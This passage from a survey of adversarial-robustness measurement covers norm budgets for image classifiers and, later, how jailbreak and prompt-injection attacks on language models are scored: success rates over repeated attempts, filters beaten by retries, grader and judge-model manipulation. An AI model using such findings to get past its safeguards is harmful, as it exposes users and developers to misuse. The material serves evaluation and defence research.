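| $\ell_\infty$ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

On images whose label had changed at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained adversarially at that budget never gave it. These percentages come from few images, but across a range of training budgets, networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 did worse on these images than the undefended network.

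Proving that a network is robust within a norm budget does not solve this problem. One MNIST network was certified to give the test-set label on at least 87% of images under every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 0.4. At that budget, its label matched people's on about 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, and that label is no longer right for many of these images.

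Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and hardly any resemble the altered images. A network can therefore rely on patterns that hold only in the data set. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST and survives $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.4, though it presumably has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits during training brought networks' answers closer to people's, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

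MNIST budgets are unusually large, so these results do not transfer directly to photographs. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that $\ell_\infty$ changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people. That is about three times the standard budget, though some defences have targeted a budget of 32/255.

### Setting the scale from the data

One response is to keep the norm but choose a budget that suits the data. Risse and colleagues measured how far each input is from the nearest input with a different label. The smallest of these distances shows where a conflict between accuracy and robustness can begin, as described earlier for three of their data sets. The table gives the smallest and largest distances for all six data sets, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1.

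| Data set | $\ell_\infty$, smallest | $\ell_\infty$, largest | $\ell_2$, smallest | $\ell_2$, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 1.00 | 3.03 | 10.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 3.61 | 18.57 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.71 | 5.24 | 47.49 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 19.54 |
| Human activity (phone sensors) | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.26 | 4.29 |

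A budget that suits one data set does not necessarily suit another. The $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is far below half the smallest distance for CIFAR-10 but slightly above half the smallest distance for the traffic signs. Which data set has the larger smallest distance also depends on the norm. The closest clothing images are farther apart than the closest CIFAR-10 images in $\ell_\infty$ but closer together in $\ell_2$. Even within the traffic signs, the $\ell_\infty$ distance varies almost ninefold, so using one budget for every sign is crude.

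These distances can also make large budgets look safer than they are. For MNIST, half the smallest distance is 0.44, yet the human study found many digits that changed class at 0.4 and some at 0.3. Risse and colleagues measured distances between images already in the data set, but an attacker can create new ones.

### Voronoi-epsilon accuracy

A more flexible approach gives each data point its own region. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, allow a change only if it stays within the budget and leaves the input closer to its starting point than to any other data point:

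$$R(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ \|x'-x\| < \|x'-z\| \ \text{ for every other data point } z\}$$

The second condition describes the Voronoi cell of $x$, the set of inputs closer to $x$ than to any other data point. Voronoi-epsilon accuracy is the share of data points for which the model correctly classifies every input that meets both conditions.

Take a point of class A at (1, 1) and a point of class B at (2, 1), with distances in $\ell_2$. At a budget of 1, each point lies in the norm ball around the other. A model that is robust at (1, 1) must therefore mislabel (2, 1) as A. No model can pass on both points, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 50%. Under the Voronoi rule, neither point's region reaches the line halfway between them, so a model that switches from A to B on that line has 100% robust accuracy at any budget.

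When the budget is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points, the new score equals ordinary robust accuracy. At larger budgets, it removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness on the training data. Kim and colleagues also proved that as the budget grows without limit, the best possible classifier copies the label of the nearest training point. Any classifier that does as well can differ from it only at points exactly on the borders between cells.

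That theorem shows a weakness of the proposal. With a pixel norm, the nearest training image may look nothing like the image being classified, since a one-pixel shift counts as a large change. The correct label also may not change at the halfway line. If the real border between A and B is at 1.2, a model is still penalised for answering B at 1.4. The method stops an attacker from using one data point as an adversarial example for another, but it does not rule out the new class-changing images that Tramèr and colleagues made. The theorem also applies only to the training points and does not establish how well the nearest-neighbour classifier handles new ones.

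### Perceptual distances and unseen attacks

Other researchers test models against several kinds of change. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks that defenders are asked not to use in training. One is an $\ell_1$ attack. The others warp the image, alter its JPEG encoding, or add fog, snow or a textured pattern called Gabor noise. The attacker optimises each change, so a few faint snowflakes in the right places can do more harm than heavy random snowfall.

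"Size 2" means something different for fog and for warping, so Kang and colleagues compare each model with networks trained against the attack in question. For an attack $A$ at six strengths, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the model at strength } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy after training against } A \text{ at strength } \varepsilon_k}$$

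A score of 50 means that the model is half as accurate as networks trained for that attack. The benchmark's main result, mUAR, is the average score over the six attacks. Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks against eight attacks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. These are some of the ImageNet-100 results.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Score against $\ell_\infty$ | Average over six unseen attacks |
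|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Between 8/255 and 16/255, the $\ell_\infty$ score rises while robustness to the unseen attacks falls, so someone who tested only $\ell_\infty$ changes would choose the wrong network. Training against $\ell_2$ changes works better and improves the score on every unseen attack except fog. Training against both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes takes twice the computation and raises the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of the training images and uses no attacks, raises the average of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its ordinary accuracy.

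Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison in *MultiRobustBench*, testing 16 defended models on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Three of the nine types limit the perturbation with an $\ell_p$ norm. The rest shift colours, move or warp pixels, alter the JPEG encoding in two ways, or limit a perceptual distance called LPIPS. LPIPS compares two images by the internal features they produce in a neural network. It matches human judgements of similarity better than $\ell_p$ norms do, but it still needs a budget.

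Dai and colleagues divide each model's accuracy under an attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained against the same attack. They report the average and the lowest of these ratios as percentages. The best average was 67.76%, from a network trained against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes with extra data. No model they tested had a lowest ratio above 3.30%. If the ResNet-18 classified 60% of images correctly under some attack, a model with a ratio of 3.30% would classify about 2% correctly, while random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time.

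The two networks with the best worst-case scores had trained against LPIPS attacks, but their ordinary accuracy was only about 72%. Attacks that move pixels around were the hardest to resist, and no model averaged more than 38.48 on elastic warping. In separate tests with LPIPS training, Dai and colleagues found that longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and that larger networks generally did worse than smaller ones.

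Both benchmarks show that a good score in one norm is a poor predictor of accuracy under the worst of many other attacks. But they replace one arbitrary choice with several, since someone has to pick the attacks and their strengths. A single severe attack can determine a worst-case score, and an average depends on how many similar attacks are in the list. Changing the norm does not solve the problem either, because the same CIFAR-10 models rank quite differently under the four common norms.

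### Comparisons with human perception

A "small" change is supposed to be small by human standards. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues compared networks with people at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Some of the images fooled people too, which partly explains the ceiling near 90% mentioned earlier. Perturbations that change an image's true class may therefore matter a little even at this budget, but they cannot account for most of the errors of today's best network.

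In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues compared networks with people in a way that does not depend on a budget. They looked at all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call its perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy, mainly with the participation ratio:

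$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. Two directions with equal variance give a value of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network is confident about vastly more images than people would be, and most of them look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" and found similar gaps for ImageNet networks and for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's participation ratio was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, even when the text was gibberish.

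Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy correlated with lower dimension, although no one had trained the networks to reduce it. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, people could recognise some samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions, including a deer, a dog and a horse.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because a class that fills most of the input space must come close to every image. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Their sampling stops as soon as the network is confident, so if a tiny step from the starting noise is enough, the samples are still almost pure noise and fill nearly every dimension. A high participation ratio may therefore partly be another measure of how easily small changes fool the network. The comparison with photographs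 also understates the range of images that people recognise, since they can identify a cat in a drawing or under a layer of noise.

### Why norms remain in use

Defenders of norm budgets can accept most of these objections. A network that changes its answer when every colour value moves by 1/255 has made a mistake under any reasonable idea of similarity. Croce and colleagues call resistance to such changes necessary but not sufficient, and Risse and colleagues also think models should at least withstand them.

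Norms also have the practical advantage that anyone can calculate exactly whether a change is within the budget. By contrast, Tramèr and colleagues needed 40 people to decide whether a few hundred digits had changed class, and LPIPS relies on a neural network that may itself misjudge some changes. Gilmer and colleagues describe a small norm budget as a way to carry labels over from original images to altered ones. If no change of that size can alter the class, every image within the budget has the same label as the original, so a computer can score millions of them without human judges. The certificates described earlier also depend on this precision, because a proof needs an exact description of the allowed changes.

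Goodfellow and colleagues meant $\ell_p$ robustness as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues judged in 2018 that the solutions had not carried over. The ImageNet-UA results are more encouraging, since training against $\ell_2$ changes raised the average score on unseen attacks from 14.0 to 50.7. They support modest budgets more than large ones, because the gains from $\ell_\infty$ training levelled off between 4/255 and 8/255 and then shrank.

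## How budgets are set for language models

A norm budget requires an original input and a way to measure how far an attacker has moved from it. Attacks on language models usually require neither. In a jailbreak, a common attack, a prompt gets the model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In prompt injection, also common, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads during a task, such as an email it is summarising. In both cases the attacker can write whatever works, so testers instead limit the attacker's effort, measured in attempts, money or working hours.

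### Why norms do not carry over

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can change a pixel by as little as 1/255, but can only swap one token for another. Testers could count the swaps, as $\ell_0$ counts changed pixels, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Swapping "now" for "not" reverses the meaning of "the brakes are now working", while translating the sentence into French changes every word and keeps the meaning.

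The output is also harder to score. An image classifier returns one label from a fixed list, and testers compare it with the correct one. A language model can comply with a request, or refuse it, in many wordings, so a grader has to decide whether the attack succeeded. The grader may be a person, a simple rule or another language model.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attributes the difficulty to discrete tokens and to output that the model generates one token at a time, but keeps the idea of a small input change. For generated text, Maloyan compares the model's probabilities for each next token before and after the change. For a system $h$ that returns a decision, the measure $R_{class}(h)$ is the average probability that the decision survives a small change. Maloyan proves that, for attacks confined to such changes, the vulnerability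 $V(h)$ satisfies

$$V(h) \le 1 - R_{class}(h)$$

Like probabilistic robustness, $R_{class}$ is an average over changes, so this bound does not cover an attacker who can choose the worst change. Maloyan also says that the usual measure, attack success rate, estimates vulnerability only to a fixed family of attacks.

### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of an attacker's goals that the attacker achieves:

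$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of goals, such as harmful requests, and $J_i$ is 1 if the grader decides the attacker achieved goal $i$ within the allowed attempts. Some developers use the same name for the share of individual attempts that succeed, which can be very different. Either way, the result depends on the prompts, the grader, the number of attempts and what the attacker knows about the model.

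*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the estimates must be accurate. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients it had.

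They found the same mistake in a published comparison of two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The older attack got a single response to each request, while the new one got 392 and kept the most promising. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

Prompt sets can violate the second condition. One evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 supposedly harmful requests, but models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the requests included questions such as how to succeed on adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the companies' policies forbids. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless.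 A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

Results also depend on what the attacker knows about the model. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, built a prompt-injection benchmark from 1,804 attacks that contestants submitted. Models that were targets in the contests tend to do worse on it, because contestants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, therefore leaves those models out of the comparison.

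### Success after many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-q)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

With $q = 1\%$, this probability is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. The number of attempts $k$ is the budget here, as $\varepsilon$ is for images, and plotting success against $k$ gives a counterpart of the robustness curve.

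These curves can also cross. Suppose one model has $q = 1\%$ on every prompt, while another has $q = 50\%$ on a tenth of the prompts and can't be broken on the rest. With one attempt per prompt, attacks succeed on 1% of prompts for the first model and 5% for the second. From the eleventh attempt on, the first model has the higher rate, and after 100 attempts the rates are 63% and 10%. The average success rate at one attempt therefore doesn't determine the rate over many attempts. Using the average $q$ in the formula overstates that rate unless every prompt is equally hard.

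Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the spread in success rates across prompts matters by sampling 49 responses per prompt from Llama 2 models under each of 49 settings. One of these settings was temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. Success at one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while success within 49 attempts rose with temperature across the whole range. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but they raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which was enough for them to succeed within 49 attempts.

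Repeating a request is therefore a strong attack on its own. On the 160 requests from the earlier evaluation, asking Llama 2 7B Chat the unaltered question up to 50 times succeeded for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model with a similar number of attempts, and most had scored below 60%. The graders differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new method should beat this baseline before researchers attribute its success to its design.

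### What developers report

Anthropic gives success rates on the Gray Swan benchmark for three different numbers of attempts. The last column shows the formula applied to the rounded rate for one attempt.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if all equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
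| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust of the other developers' models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic later released Fable 5.2, in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The formula is much less accurate at higher attempt counts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that prompt injection through a graphical interface had a success rate of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% after 200 with safeguards. If all cases were equally hard, the success rate would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt, so some cases were evidently far harder than the average suggests.

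In Anthropic's September tests on coding tasks, Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reported both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Gray Swan then repeated the test with a stronger attacker. The reported results cover models with reasoning mode on and without the extra filters that look for injected instructions.

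| Model | Attempts, first attacker | Scenarios | Scenarios, if all equally hard | Attempts, stronger attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 | 40 | 56.87% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 | 40 | 86.87% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 | 40 | 90.93% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 | 18 | 19.47% | 36 |

Opus 5 looks more robust than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but less robust against the stronger one, which shows how a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Both attackers had trained on the same 40 scenarios, which Anthropic calls a highly permissive threat model. The filters cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%, but it still broke 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filters. The filters therefore give little protection against someone who can retry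 200 times, though they make an attacker with a single attempt much less likely to succeed.

Counting successful scenarios instead of successful attempts can reverse a ranking. In a similar test on 14 tasks in a graphical interface, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. The two successes against Fable 5.1 were in different scenarios, while all five against Opus 5 were in the same one. Anthropic rightly treats a difference this small as noise.

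Such figures also describe the whole product more than any single network. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cybersecurity risk, the system can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The system did this for about 64% of requests in the stronger attacker's test. The successful attacks all came through Opus 4.8 rather than through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

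### Fitting a curve to the attempts

Testing thousands of attempts takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict success at high counts from low ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the probability that all $k$ attempts fail falls exponentially with $k$ on any single prompt, but its average over many prompts can fall much more slowly, as a power of $k$. This happens because the prompts that remain unbroken are increasingly the hard ones.

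*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that $q$ varies between prompts according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If its density near zero is proportional to $q^{a-1}$, the average failure rate at large $k$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-q)^k\big] \approx C\,k^{-a}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The table compares equally hard prompts with a Beta distribution that has the same average $q$ and $a = 0.5$.

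| Attempts | $q = 10\%$ on every prompt | $q$ varies, average 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 80% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 93.5% |

The power law depends on how many prompts have a $q$ very close to zero, and tests with few attempts reveal the least about those prompts. Llama 3 8B Instruct lacked the necessary tail of hard prompts and did not follow a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the clean power law more generally and fits a log-normal distribution of $q$ instead. Earlier work had found that the failure rate eventually falls exponentially, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited size of the data sets. Once every other prompt in a finite set has been broken, the remaining failures come from the hardest one, and their rate falls exponentially. An earlier study's forecast from a hundred attempts to a thousand is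 therefore only as reliable as its assumption about the hardest prompts.

Within the range actually tested, no such assumption is necessary. If $s$ of $M$ stored attempts on a prompt succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes a success is exactly

$$1 - \binom{M-s}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}$$

If two of 100 attempts succeed, a random selection of ten includes at least one success 19% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that this describes a real attacker only if the attempts differ from one another. In one of the paper's own experiments, all 100 attempts sent the same text to a model whose settings left almost no randomness, so they were close to one attempt repeated 100 times. The paper recommends reporting the share of distinct responses to check for this problem.

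### Grader error

Suppose an attack truly succeeds with probability $\alpha$. The grader recognises a true success with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and wrongly reports one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result for one attempt per goal:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the grader judges 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first system, it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly reports 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Equal grader accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Real graders' error rates also vary between models. Researchers who attacked Claude 2.1 found that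 their graders often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models.

False positives matter most for robust models. If 0.1% of attempts truly succeed and the grader has a 2% false-positive rate, nearly all recorded successes are mistakes. Repeated attempts make this worse because each one is another chance for a grading error. If these errors were independent, a model that never fails would still have at least one false success in 87% of cases after 100 attempts.

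A stricter rule for counting an attack as successful reduces false positives but misses more real successes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (June 2026) counted an attack as successful if most of three judge models agreed. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), required at least four of five. If each judge independently recognised 90% of successes, the first rule would record 97% of them and the second 92%. Rates from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model. Judge models can also be attacked. Maloyan's strongest attack manipulated one small judge model 73.8% of the time.

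### Money and expert time

Some attempts take more resources than others, so some testers report the resources needed to find an attack that works reliably. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) look for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, they tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on four models.

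| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,000 |

The last two figures are statistical lower limits for an attacker who searches in the same way. They don't cover attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which Timm and colleagues left out. Experts assembled another 500 combinations, which produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini, but still none for the other two.

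The dollar amounts depend heavily on definitions. For cyberattacks, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts Grok's price at $24, the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding a single jailbreak by multiplying the price per attempt by the expected number of candidates and the attempts spent on each, with a correction for near-duplicates. The result, $206, assumes an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests and confirms only the promising ones on about a hundred. Without the quick first check, Grok's cost rises to $954 and Gemini's rises from $581 to about $6,200. The models' order stays the same under all these changes.

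A weakness of this measure is that the developer sets the price per attempt. Doubling that price would double the cost of breaking a model without improving its safeguards.

The grader also affects the price. On 600 human-labelled responses, it wrongly reported a success in 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of real successes. A jailbreak that worked on every request would therefore score about 76% on average, just above the 75% bar, and 73% for explosives, which is below it. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have missed jailbreaks. They argue that this doesn't distort comparisons, since the miss rates for a Grok and a Gemini model were similar, at 23.0% and 24.7%. People found no successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models in that sample, so the miss rate for those models is unknown.

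A budget of expert time captures skill and persistence that an automated search lacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over about six months. The institute still broke every system it tested.

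Protection also differed by subject. Finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A report of the time should therefore state the subject, much as a value of $\varepsilon$ needs a norm. The time also depends on the testers' skill and tools, and better tools could shorten it even if the model stayed the same. It covers only the first discovery. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

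## Whether the estimates can be trusted

Apart from certificates, most robustness scores for real networks depend on an attack that may have missed adversarial examples. When an attack fails, the model may be strong or the attack may be weak, and the score is the same in both cases. A missed adversarial example can only raise the estimates of robust accuracy, minimal distance, adversarial sparsity and distributional robust accuracy, so any such error makes the model look more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

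The error differs between models, so rankings can be wrong too. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) lists the accuracy that the inventors of several defences claimed and the lowest accuracy that outside researchers had measured since.

| Defence | Data set and budget | Claimed | Measured later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | MNIST, $\ell_0$ 112 | 99.06% | 3.6% |
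| Logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training | Reduced ImageNet images, $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 | 27.9% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 47.04% | 44.71% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | 89.62% | 88.42% |

Estimated distances can be just as misleading. Brendel and colleagues built an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary towards the original, since gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary. On the MNIST network in the last row, Carlini and Wagner's attack gave a median $\ell_2$ distance of 3.24, and the new attack gave 1.15. On the CIFAR-10 network, the medians were close, at 0.75 and 0.72 respectively.

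### Gradient masking

Many of the largest errors in these estimates come from gradient masking. Suppose a model has a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, and the correct label leads by a margin of $0.65 - x$. At $x = 0.42$ the prediction is correct and the nearest misclassified input is 0.23 away. The margin has a slope of −1, so an attacker using the gradient would raise $x$.

Now the defender rounds every input up to the next tenth before classifying it. The margin becomes a step function, with a value of 0.15 for inputs above 0.4, 0.05 above 0.5 and −0.05 above 0.6. Each step is flat, so PGD never moves from its starting point. With a budget of 0.2, PGD starts at a random point between 0.22 and 0.62 and succeeds only if that point is above 0.6, which happens one time in 20. The model looks safer, but rounding has reduced the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.18.

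Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which the design of a defence can ruin gradients, and a remedy for each:

- Rounding and similar operations leave no usable gradient. The attacker runs the defence as it is to get the output, but calculates the gradient as if the rounding were absent. In the example, the slope is −1 again and the attack soon passes 0.6.
- Random components make each gradient unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
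- Long chains of repeated computation make gradients vanish or explode. The attacker searches only among inputs that the repeated computation leaves unchanged, which removes the need to follow the chain.

Croce and Hein found that large logits in the network from Atzmon and colleagues made almost every entry of the gradient exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective.

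### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose white-box robustness was claimed but not proved. Seven relied on ruined gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of them and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the rest. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training.

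Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got around every one, often reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model.

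They needed no new techniques. In many cases, the inventors of a defence had tested it with an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting the attack to their own. One of the 13 defences, the one from Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the predictions jump when the input changes slightly. AutoAttack's gradient-free component had been more effective against this defence than its gradient-based ones.

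Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not mean every defence fails. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks. But no single strategy would have beaten all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. If they are right, a good score under AutoAttack or any other fixed set of attacks does not establish that a new kind of defence works.

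### Checks on an evaluation

Some weak attacks give themselves away through results that a competent attack could not produce. Carlini and colleagues recommend a long list of checks, including these:

| What should happen | What is probably wrong if it does not |
|---|---|
| A larger budget never makes the attack less successful | The attack is faulty, because every smaller change is still allowed |
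| Accuracy reaches zero with an unlimited budget | The attack gets stuck, because it could simply turn the image into one of another class |
| Many small steps work better than one large step | The step size is unsuitable, or the attack stops at a low peak of the loss |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks on nearly every image | The model masks its gradients |
| Random search finds no errors that the attack missed | The attack is failing where even blind guessing works |
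| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The attack stopped too early |
| The attack succeeds once the defence's random choices are fixed | The attack has a fault unrelated to the randomness |

Some of these checks have natural reference points. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into the same plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models at 8/255 usually need 100 to 1,000 steps to converge, but one defence took a million. Random search would expose the staircase model quickly, since one in 20 of its guesses finds an error.

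Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". Athalye and colleagues had published a shorter list of five warning signs, and later papers treated the absence of all five as proof that a defence was not masking gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where passing this shorter test was not sufficient. The defence adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network, and its inventors had reported none of the five signs.

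Popovic and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to a network's weights, using 100 ImageNet classes and a budget of 4/255. Without the noise, the network had 50.94% accuracy under PGD. With the noise, accuracy appeared to rise to 60.60%, but it fell to 44.50% when the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws. The noise had therefore lowered accuracy by more than 6 points, not raised it by almost 10. Evaluators using the longer list would have caught this, because the list also includes averaging over a defence's randomness.

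### The Attack Optimality Index

Checks can expose a bad attack but do not measure how good an attack is. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, introduced a measure for this, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index. It compares one attack with the combined results of a whole pool. For each image, they take the smallest harmful change that any attack in the pool found. The robustness curve for these distances is the attack frontier, and the index for attack $a$ is

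$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\mathrm{RA}(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - S_a}{\mathrm{RA}(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - S_*}$$

Here $\mathrm{RA}(0)$ is ordinary accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, $S_a$ is the area under the attack's curve up to that budget, and $S_*$ is the area under the frontier over the same range. If the attack never succeeded, the area under its curve would be $\mathrm{RA}(0)\,\varepsilon_0$.

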